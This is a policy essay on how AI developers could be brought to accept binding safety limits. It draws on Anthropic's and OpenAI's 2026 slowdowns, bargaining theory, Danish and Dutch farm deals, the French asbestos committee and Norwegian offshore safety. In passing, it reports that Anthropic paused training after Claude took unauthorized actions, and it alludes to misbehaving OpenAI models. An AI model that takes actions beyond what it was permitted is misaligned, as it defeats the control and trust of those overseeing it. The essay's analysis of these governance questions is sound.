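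In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case it could make to others. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards for more capable models might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible". It said that it could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

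Version 3.0 still promises delay in two situations:

- Anthropic is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

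A promise to match careful rivals has some value, because in the table a firm gains by breaking the limit even when its rival keeps it. If every developer made the same promise and could verify the others' safeguards, the limit might hold. But one careless competitor releases Anthropic from its promise, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival.

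In April, after readers had found the wording unclear, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. It called this a clarification and not a change of substance, which is right, since being free to pause doesn't commit it to pausing. By July, in version 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. In April it also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of its directors, the power to approve outside reviewers of its risk reports. But in July it stopped sharing the fully unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now has to share them with at least 200 employees.

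### Restraint without a commitment

Both companies nevertheless slowed down in the second half of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework. New monitoring would use about 20 percent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's own policy played some part in the slowdown. By September the company had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

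Anthropic did not follow at first. In August, it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that it had halted some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

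So each company slowed down after its own models had misbehaved, and Anthropic did not slow down merely because OpenAI's models had. Olson's condition would predict this, since the firm that causes an incident bears the blame and the legal risk. But a firm also learns about its own models from an incident, so the incidents may have changed the estimate of *H* as much as the share *s*. Evidence from two companies over a few weeks is too limited to separate these explanations.

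OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI wants shared standards so that more cautious companies do not fall behind, and notes that the proposal lacked specifics and did not mention government involvement.

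Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that competition can also favour safety through a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safe practice is feasible and rivals copy it so as not to lose staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, which is some evidence for this effect. But publishing a framework demands little of a company. The race to the top means that a firm loses more when its reputation suffers, and it will work only while that loss exceeds the gain from going faster.

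Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. He proposes a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Acting alone, the company accepts roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait he proposes for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. Over six generations of models, the waits would total only twelve weeks.

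Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the restraint to be ruinous, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

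Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise these steps over time. On 2 December, its policy page still listed the July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy as current, so the company could drop the 14-day wait without revising the policy.

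## Making failure to agree costly for the industry

Anthropic can drop its 14-day wait because it would lose little. The Swedish confederations in 1938 and the Dutch federations in 1982 had more to lose, since each expected a law it disliked if the talks failed. How much an industry will accept depends largely on what it expects to happen without a deal, and a government can change that expectation before the talks begin.

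### The shadow of hierarchy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf developed the idea of the shadow of hierarchy in the 1990s. When two independent parties negotiate, either can walk away and keep what it has, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off. But if the state can impose a rule when talks fail, a firm compares the deal with that rule and may accept quite costly terms without the state ever using its power.

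The threat of legislation works only if the state could carry it out and seems likely to. A government may lack the majority to pass a law, or know too little about the industry to write a workable one.

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied self-regulation in the European paper and plastics industries. They found that the threat of legislation made firms willing to regulate themselves. But once the agreements had prevented legislation, the authorities exercised only weak control over how firms carried them out. The two industries then performed differently because their market incentives differed. Paper mills, for example, buy waste paper as a raw material, so they have a reason to recycle it even without a law.

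A credible threat to legislate can also fail. Meyer studied European intermodal transport, in which containers travel by lorry, train and ship without being unpacked. The industry found the European Commission's threat very credible, and public bodies had fairly strong control over the private talks, but self-regulation still did not produce the expected result. One possible reason is that firms can all want an agreement to avoid legislation and still disagree about its terms.

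### How much a firm will accept

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled the bargain between a regulator and a polluter. Let *q* be the probability that the state legislates if the talks fail, *R* what the legislated limit would cost the firm, and *N* what the negotiated limit would cost it. A firm that cares only about expected cost accepts the negotiated limit if

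*N* ≤ *q* × *R*.

If a legislated limit would cost a firm $10 billion and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the firm will accept a negotiated limit that costs up to $3 billion. If the chance is 5 percent, it will accept one that costs up to only $0.5 billion.

The regulator also has a minimum, because it won't sign a deal that is worse for the public than what it expects from the legislature. Suppose that fully meeting the legislated limit brings the public $20 billion of benefit, and partly meeting it brings a proportional share. Suppose too that a firm choosing its own methods can meet the whole limit for $8 billion instead of $10 billion, and that its cost rises with the square of strictness, so the first steps are the cheapest. The table shows what each side would sign, with strictness as a percentage of the legislated limit.

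| Chance of legislation | Most the firm will pay | Strictest deal the firm accepts | Weakest deal the regulator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | 25% | 3% |
| 30% | $3 billion | 61% | 16% |
| 80% | $8 billion | 100% | 50% |

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), shows that there is always a deal both sides prefer to failure. But that deal may be very weak. At 30 percent, it could fall anywhere between 16 and 61 percent of the legislated limit, depending on who bargains better. A strong enough threat makes the ideal limit possible, as in the bottom row, but does not guarantee it. So a council that lets the industry draft the text and has officials only approve it should expect a limit near the weakest the regulator would accept, even under a serious threat.

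The model takes *q* as given, but firms can influence it by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treats the probability of legislation as the outcome of a lobbying contest. In the example above, a firm that could lower *q* from 30 to 5 percent would cut the most it has to concede from $3 billion to $0.5 billion, so it could sensibly spend up to $2.5 billion on lobbying. American AI investors have reasoned similarly. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

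When several firms are involved, some will try to leave the cost to others, which Segerson and Miceli found can make an agreement less likely. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) studied a threat to impose an emissions tax on a whole industry if it missed a common target. They found that a sub-group of firms would still take part. Suppose ten firms each expect legislation to cost them $3 billion, and meeting the target costs $11 billion in total. Four firms can meet it for $2.75 billion each, less than the law would cost them. If one left, the other three would have to pay $3.67 billion each and would give up, bringing on the legislation, so the fourth stays. The target is met, but the other six firms pay nothing, and in AI the four careful firms would also lose ground to their rivals.

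The other weakness is that the threat of legislation can fade after the signing. If *q* then falls from 30 to 5 percent, a firm that accepted a cost of $3 billion would save all of it by breaking the deal, while the expected cost of legislation would be only $0.5 billion. Héritier and Eckert found this pattern. A state can prevent this by writing the penalty into law when the parties sign, or by setting a date on which a harsher rule takes effect unless firms have met the target.

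### Denmark's Green Tripartite

On 24 June 2024 the Danish government signed a deal on farming with six organisations: Landbrug & Fødevarer (which represents farmers and food companies), the country's main nature conservation society, two trade unions, the industry confederation and the association of municipalities. The name Green Tripartite is loose, since the conservation society and the municipalities joined the usual three parties of government, employers and unions.

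The main limit is a tax on greenhouse gases from livestock, which the BBC's *Flatulence tax* calls the world's first on agricultural emissions. It starts in 2030 at DKK 300 per tonne and, according to the Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Skatteinitiativer i aftale om grøn trepart*, rises by DKK 90 a year to DKK 750 in 2035. Under the Danish government's *Aftale om et Grønt Danmark* (2024), farmers may deduct 60 percent of the average emissions for each type of animal. If the average cow emitted 5 tonnes a year, a farmer would pay only for emissions above 3 tonnes per cow. In 2030, that would be DKK 600 for an average cow, or DKK 120 for each tonne emitted. Cutting a tonne would still save the full DKK 300, and a farmer who got down to 3 tonnes per cow would pay nothing.

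An expert group had proposed a tax of DKK 750, 375 or 125 per tonne in February 2024. The effective rate in the deal starts almost exactly at the lowest option and reaches DKK 300 in 2035. Farmers who thought the three options equally likely would have expected about DKK 417, so Landbrug & Fødevarer did somewhat better than that. The government also offered to return the first two years' revenue to farmers and to work towards a fund of about DKK 40 billion for turning farmland into forest and wetland.

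The state's fallback was unusually concrete, and much of it existed before the talks. Folketinget's *Lov om ændring af lov om husdyrbrug og anvendelse af gødning m.v* (2023), passed in April, lets the environment minister set rules for how livestock farms build and run their facilities to cut greenhouse gases, without another vote in parliament. Danish climate law required a 70 percent cut in national emissions by 2030, and European Union water law required Denmark to take the measures its polluted coastal waters needed by 2027. The government also led a majority coalition, so Landbrug & Fødevarer had little reason to think waiting would help.

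The parties then wrote further threats into the deal, mostly on nitrogen, which runs off fields and suffocates coastal waters:

- If too little farmland had changed use, the government would tighten nitrogen rules in 2027, in the worst areas up to the point at which farmers would in practice have to leave fields fallow.
- If landowners in those areas had not volunteered enough land by mid-2026, the government would decide by the end of the year how to meet the target, with more state purchases, stricter rules and, if necessary, expropriation.
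- From 2028, owners of carbon-rich, low-lying soils would pay DKK 40 per tonne on their emissions if they refused to join a project to take the land out of cultivation.

The government also promised to explore expropriating low-lying land for climate reasons, for instance where one owner blocked a large project. It wanted a model that left expropriated owners no better off than those who had volunteered. If expropriation paid more than the agreement, owners would have a reason to hold out.

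On 18 November 2024, the three governing parties and four others in parliament signed the Danish government's *Aftale om Implementering af et Grønt Danmark* (2024), a framework agreement to carry out the deal. Because the signatories included opposition parties on both the left and the right, the farm lobby could not expect one election to undo it. The agreement was tested in 2026, an election year, when a new coalition took office. According to Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026), the coalition's programme kept the livestock tax and the land conversion, and halted the building and expansion of conventional pig farms until the government had written new rules.

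The details of the deal have changed more than its principle. The deal scheduled a tax on agricultural lime to phase in from 2028, but the government postponed it to 2030 (Ipsen, 2025, *Ny afgift på urenset spildevand fra 2027*). In June 2026 the parties behind the deal agreed on a new model for regulating nitrogen in 2027, with DKK 1.23 billion in compensation for farmers (B.T., 2026, *Landbruget får milliardstor kompensation i ny kvælstofaftale*). Landbrug & Fødevarer still accused parliament in August of repeatedly breaking the premises of the deal, and in September it counted ten breaches, including changed environmental targets and harsher nitrogen rules (Andersen, 2026, *L&F tæller ti brud på trepartens forudsætninger*).

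These complaints suggest that the fallback was real, since a threat that never hurt anyone would not have provoked them. But if an industry concludes that the state will tighten the rules whether or not it signs, it has less reason to sign next time. In the model, the firm accepts *N* under the agreement to avoid *R*, so a state that imposes part of *R* anyway adds to the firm's burden after it has signed.

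On 26 November 2026 the Danish Climate Council, the government's independent expert body, estimated that the deal might fall about 1.4 million tonnes short of its target of at least 2.2 million tonnes of cuts in 2030. Jyllands-Posten's *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports that the council wants to review the livestock tax in 2027, five years earlier than planned, because important details, including the deduction and the rate after 2035, remain open. Landbrug & Fødevarer objects to any fundamental change or marked increase before the tax starts. Its objection is understandable, but if firms can hold the state to a weak first offer until 2032, they gain time as well as a lower rate.

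A new agreement on 4 December changed the threat against owners of low-lying soils. They may keep cultivating the soils without paying the charge, but must pay it retroactively if they later refuse a specific project (Malat, 2026, *Ny aftale om lavbundsjorder*). This fits the original aim of charging only those who refuse, but it also means that the state collects nothing until somebody has a project to offer. One farmer, who has waited nine years for a wetland project on his land, told the newspaper he would rather pay from 2028 than risk a retroactive bill.

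### The Dutch farm accord

The Netherlands had much the same problem and failed to get a deal. In 2019 its highest administrative court struck down the permit system that let farms and builders emit nitrogen near protected nature. Mark Rutte's coalition then planned to halve nitrogen emissions by 2030 and set aside about €24 billion for the change. After large protests by farmers in 2022, the agriculture minister, Piet Adema, invited farm organisations, nature groups, provinces and food companies to negotiate an accord on the future of farming. He needed LTO Nederland, the main farm organisation, more than any other party.

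The government offered money and long-term certainty in return for lower emissions and a tighter link between the size of dairy herds and the area of grassland. If the talks failed, it would write the rules itself, with compulsory purchase of farms as a last resort.

That fallback weakened while the parties were still talking. In March 2023 the Farmer–Citizen Movement (BBB), which opposed the nitrogen plans, won the provincial elections, which also decide the make-up of the Senate. The Christian Democrats, a coalition party with many rural voters, then wanted to reopen the 2030 deadline, and the cabinet put off the question until after the farm talks. LTO could reasonably expect a milder fallback if it waited.

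LTO walked out in June 2023, saying that the cabinet had given farmers too little assurance that they could make a living under the new rules. The cabinet fell within three weeks, over asylum policy. The coalition that took office in July 2024 gave BBB the agriculture ministry and scrapped the fund. LTO's members lost the money but also avoided the rules that came with it. The courts remained a threat, though a court can hold a government to a target without choosing which farms must change. In January 2025 a court in The Hague ordered the state to meet its 2030 nitrogen target, in a case brought by Greenpeace.

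The contrast fits the model well, since the organisation that faced the stronger fallback signed and the other did not, but two cases can't prove that the fallback made the difference. The Danish tax would not start for more than five years, whereas Dutch livestock farmers near nature reserves feared losing their farms much sooner, so *N* was probably higher for them too. Still, LTO had less to fear in June 2023 than six months earlier. A designer can prevent this by using a deadline in existing law or a power that a minister already holds, because neither disappears when a coalition party backs down.

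### The threat to American AI developers

Not every AI developer sees a law as a threat. Amodei has asked for a mandatory waiting period because it would bind his rivals too. The threat of a law still puts pressure on developers who expect it to hurt them, and on any developer once the talks turn to a limit stricter than the one it proposed.

Three states have already passed laws on frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026 and requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting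 in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These duties are already law, but they cost developers little. Fines in New York reach $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. None of the three laws makes a developer stop training or delay a release because a model is too dangerous, so a developer that fears only these laws would concede little more than better paperwork. But each new law can go further than the last, as Illinois did with audits. State legislatures are for now the most credible source of a stricter rule, and developers can't easily give up customers in California and New York to escape one.

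Congress has proposals that would cost much more. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each of the three main ones would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what else they demand:

| Proposal | What it adds | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Not law |
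| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm that models cause without the developer's intent, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer; most measures would start after 18 months |

Suppose an approval rule like Schiff's would cost a developer $10 billion in delayed releases. By the earlier arithmetic, the developer would accept a council limit costing up to $3 billion if it put the chance of such a law at 30 percent, but only up to $0.5 billion if it put the chance at 5 percent.

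Over the next year or two, the chance of a federal law that imposes limits this costly seems closer to 5 percent. The White House opposes federal legislation on frontier AI and has relied on voluntary arrangements, after an attempt at an executive order failed. If the president vetoed a bill, two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override him. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act would also cost developers less because of its 18-month delay, since they could release several generations of models before most of the act applied. The easiest compromise is a mild one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, which most of them already do.

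The probability of legislation can rise quickly, however. LawAI, a legal research institute, recounts that the Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill. Trahan agreed, writing that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. They published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. An accident that killed people would probably move votes faster still. The best time to negotiate a binding limit may therefore be the weeks after an incident, with the penalties in place before attention fades.

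Opponents of regulation have meanwhile tried to remove the states' power to act. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that in June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee rewrote a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to make compliance a condition of federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit can delay one and make other legislatures hesitate.

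The draft of June 2026 offered federal rules in return for a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that it could have overridden all three state laws on frontier developers. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Democrats who co-chair a House commission on AI said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. ArcaMax reported that Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned the floor set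 by state laws into a federal ceiling. By December, none of the three federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

Developers would much rather have one national rule than many state ones, so a government could offer to override state rules in exchange for a binding limit. The override should come late and last only a short time. If Congress overrode the states before the council had written its limit, it would remove the most credible threat to developers, which is state regulation. A three-year override is better than a ten-year one because developers would know that the states could soon regulate again if the council had achieved nothing.

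Foreign governments add some pressure. On 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release and raised the possibility of an international body to verify compliance. But the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories could require testing for any model sold in their markets, including those from American developers, but they could not stop an American developer from training a dangerous model at home.

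Denmark's 2023 law suggests that the American threat would be strongest if Congress gave a regulator the power to delay or block a model and left a council to negotiate the detailed limits. If the council had not agreed by a fixed date, the regulator's own rule would take effect. The regulator would therefore already have its power while developers were negotiating. All three federal proposals include a blocking power. Even the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding standards itself, would strengthen a council's bargaining position more than a much stricter bill with no prospect of passing.

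## Choosing who sits on the body and what they may decide

A serious threat of legislation gives developers a reason to bargain, but the body also needs someone else who wants a strict limit and can recognise a weak one. France had a tripartite committee on asbestos from 1982 to 1995, but hardly anyone on it met both conditions, and the country kept using asbestos until 1997.

### The French asbestos committee

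French firms used asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral fibre, in roofing cement, insulation, brakes and protective clothing. People who breathe the fibres can develop cancer of the lung or its lining, often decades later. The World Health Organization had classed every variety as carcinogenic by 1977. That August, France set its first exposure limit for asbestos, the highest concentration the law allows in workplace air, at an average of two fibres per millilitre over eight hours.

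A 2005 French Senate inquiry into asbestos traced the Comité permanent amiante (CPA, Permanent Asbestos Committee) to Dominique Moyen, who ran the INRS, a workplace safety institute that employers and unions govern jointly. After a 1982 asbestos conference in Montreal, Moyen proposed that everyone concerned keep meeting informally. Producers, doctors, officials from several ministries and all the main union confederations except Force ouvrière agreed. The committee and its working groups met 98 times in thirteen years.

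The committee worked from the Paris offices of a public relations firm paid by asbestos producers, and the INRS contributed to travel and running costs. Producers had long considered such bodies useful. At an industry conference in London in 1971, the British chairman urged companies to help write the regulations that governments were preparing. He said British rules would have been far harsher without a research council that the industry had created.

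The committee wrote notices for managers and workers on the dangers of asbestos and how to avoid them, and brochures on treating the sprayed asbestos already in buildings. Its doctrine was "controlled use", the idea that firms could go on using asbestos safely if they kept the dust down. Yet researchers at the Montreal conference had presented evidence that meeting the exposure limits did not protect workers from cancer.

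In 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed banning asbestos. The committee's scientific working group said the people who wrote the American study had no standing in the field, and recommended attacking it as pseudo-scientific. The committee decided to send its critique to four French ministers, with copies to those ministries' representatives on the committee, who would see that it went through the official procedure. Each ministry would therefore receive the critique partly through its own representative on the committee that wrote it.

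Doctors on the committee also believed that industry had no substitute for asbestos. Patrick Brochard, who advised the committee from 1988, said that producers and the industry ministry had told them so. Other countries were already reinforcing cement with cellulose and synthetic fibres. French industry could evidently do without nearly all its asbestos. When France banned asbestos from 1 January 1997, it allowed temporary exceptions where no safer substitute existed, and consumption still fell from about 35,000 tonnes in 1996 to 200 tonnes in 1997.

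The exposure limit was also weak. According to the Sénat, the United States adopted a limit of 0.5 fibres per millilitre in 1983, while France kept its limit of 2 until 1987. France then moved to 0.5 for crocidolite (blue asbestos) and 1 for other varieties, nearly three months after the deadline in a European directive. It changed its rules again in 1992 to follow another directive. So although the committee sat for thirteen years, the reductions came from European law. The eight-hour average also allowed short periods of high exposure. A workshop with 8 fibres per millilitre for two hours and none for the other six would average exactly 2. Enforcement was even worse. Brochard said that levels in shipyards had been 100 to 1,000 times the legal limit.

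Workers breathed the dust, so by Olson's condition their unions should have been the industry's natural opponents. Serge Dufour of the CGT, one of the confederations on the committee, described how the employer at a factory in Paray-le-Monial conceded in 1977 that asbestos was toxic, then asked the workers' representatives to choose between carrying on and closing the plant. Marcel Royez, who led an association of accident victims, called this a choice between the coffin and the job centre. The job would go at once, whereas cancer might come in thirty years or not at all. Some workers preferred a bonus for the risk. This was a plain case of double representation, in which the unions helped to protect a product that was killing their members. Force ouvrière had stayed off the committee and was freer to object. Its representative told the senators that the committee's principal crime was to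 claim that anyone could control the use of asbestos.

The state stopped examining the question for itself. According to Claude Got, a professor who had the committee's minutes put online, nobody in the health ministry's main directorate was in charge of asbestos. Two members of parliament asked for labour inspectors' reports from 1975 to 1995 on one Saint-Gobain plant, and the ministry could not find any. In September 1992 the government presented the committee's work to parliament as a model and said that controlled use needed no change. Jean-Luc Pasquier, who attended for the labour ministry, insisted that the committee never made policy, but admitted that the ministry had noticed the producers' lobbying only in the early 1990s. The committee may well have had no formal power, but its opinions carried weight because no public body was producing its own.

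The committee explains only part of the delay. The 1977 decree had reassured many unions before the committee existed, and Britain banned asbestos two years after France. Tripartism also does not always protect a dangerous product. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, all more corporatist than France, had banned at least crocidolite by 1982. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *French Asbestos Legacy* cites the senators' estimate of 35,000 asbestos deaths in France between 1965 and 1995, and their forecast of another 60,000 to 100,000 in the 25 years from 2005. Because the disease develops so slowly, many of those people had breathed the fibres before 1982.

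The committee's critics have not succeeded in the criminal courts. Investigators placed four of its leading figures, including Moyen, under formal investigation (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Des dirigeants du CPA mis en examen*), but France's highest court later upheld the decision to drop charges against several people linked to the committee. Almost 2,000 people then summoned 14 former officials, executives and doctors directly before a Paris court, which voided the summons because it did not connect each defendant's conduct to particular victims (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Amiante : la justice refuse la tenue d'un procès pénal*).

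The case against Eternit, once France's leading producer of asbestos cement, ended in September 2024. Court experts had concluded that nobody could date the workers' exposure precisely enough to establish who was responsible (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Amiante : non-lieu définitif dans le dossier Eternit*, 2024). At the end of that month, 33 of the 76 asbestos proceedings that specialist courts and prosecutors had handled since 2003 were still open (Assemblée nationale, *Responsabilités pénales s'agissant des victimes de l'amiante*). The state fared worse than its officials, as the highest administrative court held it liable in 2004 for failing to regulate asbestos specifically (Assemblée nationale, *Maladies professionnelles*).

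No committee member has so far faced a criminal penalty for supporting a weak limit. Someone designing such a body cannot count on the courts to impose one later, especially when the harm is slow or hard to trace.

### Norway's offshore oil industry

In Norway, companies and unions also meet the state in standing forums on offshore safety, but a public regulator keeps the power to decide. The regulator, Havtil, whose English name was the Petroleum Safety Authority until 2024, describes the arrangement in *Tripartite collaboration explained*. Havtil's director general chairs the Safety Forum, where senior executives, safety specialists and other decision-makers from the industry's parties debate the main hazards. The energy ministry attends only as an observer. Havtil, not the forum, licenses platforms, and it can also issue orders and impose sanctions.

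Another tripartite forum, Working Together for Safety, looks more like the French committee. It has run since 2001, and Offshore Norge, the association of operators and suppliers, administers it. Employers' associations pay for it, and the main unions are members. Industry money is less dangerous here because the forum isn't the state's only source of advice, and companies still need the regulator's consent to start up a platform.

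*Boxing and Dancing* (Rosness and Forseth, 2014) treats this collaboration as an integral part of the regulatory regime. The title refers to parties that fight over some issues and cooperate on others, year after year. Workers can fight because the safety representatives they elect have a legal right to halt work when there is immediate danger. Offshore accidents are also sudden and public. After the Alexander L. Kielland platform capsized in 1980 and killed 123 people, no employer could plausibly claim that the danger was thirty years away.

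Research funded by Norway's Research Council found that safety rules had developed differently offshore than on land, largely because of strong tripartite cooperation (Norwegian Government's *Follow-up of the HSE regime*). In a 2018 White Paper, the government concluded that the regime worked well and should continue. In January 2019, however, the country's auditor general was more critical of the regulator. Riksrevisjonen's *Investigation of the PSA's follow-up of health, safety and environment*, which mainly covers 2013 to 2017, found that supervision had little effect on how companies dealt with safety problems in the cases examined.

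The worst example was Goliat, a platform in the Barents Sea operated by the Italian company Eni. Riksrevisjonen's *Petroleumstilsynet har liten påvirkning på oljeselskapenes sikkerhetsarbeid* (2019) found that the regulator let Eni start it up before it was safe enough, and that the regulator generally did not use its sanctions when it needed to. The auditors also found that the regulator followed up accidents and workers' reports of concern well. They chose their four cases for their risk and importance, so the findings show how the regulator handled difficult cases, not how it performed on average.

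At a parliamentary hearing on the report, covered in Petro.no's *Vi har hatt for stor tillit til oljeselskapene*, politicians complained that Norway had trusted the oil companies too much. The head of the industry's association defended the regulator's supervision as competent and professional, but this carries little weight because the association speaks for the companies being supervised. A regulator that regularly meets executives in forums may become reluctant to punish them. But the auditors criticised the regulator's follow-up, not the forums, and one politician at the hearing blamed the failure to strengthen the regulator after the oil price fell in 2014. The evidence doesn't show which of these mattered more.

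The regulator chose "safe, strong and clear" as its main theme for 2019 and measured its work that year against the auditors' findings (Petroleum Safety Authority's *Annual Report PSA 2019*). The auditors had been able to identify and criticise one agency's decision within about three years of Goliat's first oil, whereas French senators were still arguing with witnesses, a decade after the asbestos committee last met, about whether it had decided anything.

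### Appointments, money and votes

The French committee recruited its members informally. Brochard was a junior hospital doctor when his superior, who was already involved, asked him to attend. Pasquier thought his own superiors might not have known their department was represented. A council for AI should instead let each outside organisation choose its own representatives, and have a public authority appoint the independent members for fixed terms. Developers should have no say in either choice, because they would prefer opponents who are easy to work with.

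Industry can pay for a council without controlling it if the law fixes the amount several years ahead and the regulator collects it. Developers then cannot cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. Public members can also hold a majority on a body that industry funds, as they do on FINRA's board.

The voting rule is easy to underestimate. Suppose developers hold 4 of a council's 12 seats. The table shows how many of the other eight members they would have to win over.

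| Votes needed to pass a motion | To block a new limit | To loosen an existing limit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 (simple majority) | 2 | 3 |
| 8 of 12 (two-thirds) | 1 | 4 |
| 12 of 12 (unanimity) | 0 | 8 |

Bargaining between employers and unions normally requires both sides to agree. This works for wages because both sides usually lose from a strike. But if a council fails to agree on a new safety limit, there is no limit, which is what a reluctant developer wants. A council could avoid this by requiring 7 votes to tighten a limit and 8 to loosen one. If the parties insist on unanimity, a stricter rule has to take effect automatically when they fail to agree.

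Secrecy let the French committee present its opinions as the agreed view of everyone concerned. In June 1995 Brochard and a colleague wrote to the housing minister that the committee had done very good work, but Brochard later told the senators that it should never have existed. If members had to sign each recommendation, and could publish a minority opinion with the limit they would have chosen, a minister could see whether the doctors agreed with the producers. The negotiations themselves are better held in private. Kok and Van Veen probably could not have traded away price compensation in front of their members. A council can negotiate in private and still publish the final text, the votes and the reasons for dissent.

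An advisory council needs a regulator that can judge its advice. The French ministries kept all their legal powers but hardly used them, because they had too few people who could assess the committee's claims. The regulator needs its own technical staff and should have to publish its reasons whenever it accepts or rejects the council's advice. Congress has yet to give any regulator the power to block a dangerous AI model, so a purely advisory council founded in the United States now would start without an effective regulator, much as the French committee did.

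### Who could sit opposite AI developers

No group in AI combines the advantages of a Norwegian offshore safety representative, who knows the platform, can stop the work, and answers to colleagues who might die in an accident.

| Group | What it knows | What it can withhold | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trade unions | How AI affects work, but little about the models | Labour at firms that use AI, and political support | Members across the economy |
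| Developers' own staff | More than anyone outside the company | Scarce skills, and silence about hazards | Themselves, though the developer pays them |
| Insurers | How to price losses, with little data on AI disasters | Cover | Shareholders |
| Customer industries | How models fail in use | Purchases | Their own shareholders, who gain from better models |
| Public representatives | What the public will tolerate | Approval, if their votes count | Whoever appoints them |

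**General trade unions** would find it easier to resist AI developers than the French asbestos unions found it to resist their employers, because most of their members do not work for AI companies and a developer cannot threaten to close their workplaces. The members of a broad confederation would also bear a larger share of the harm from a disaster than a developer would. But the confederation might trade a safety limit for something its members want more, such as retraining or protection from layoffs.

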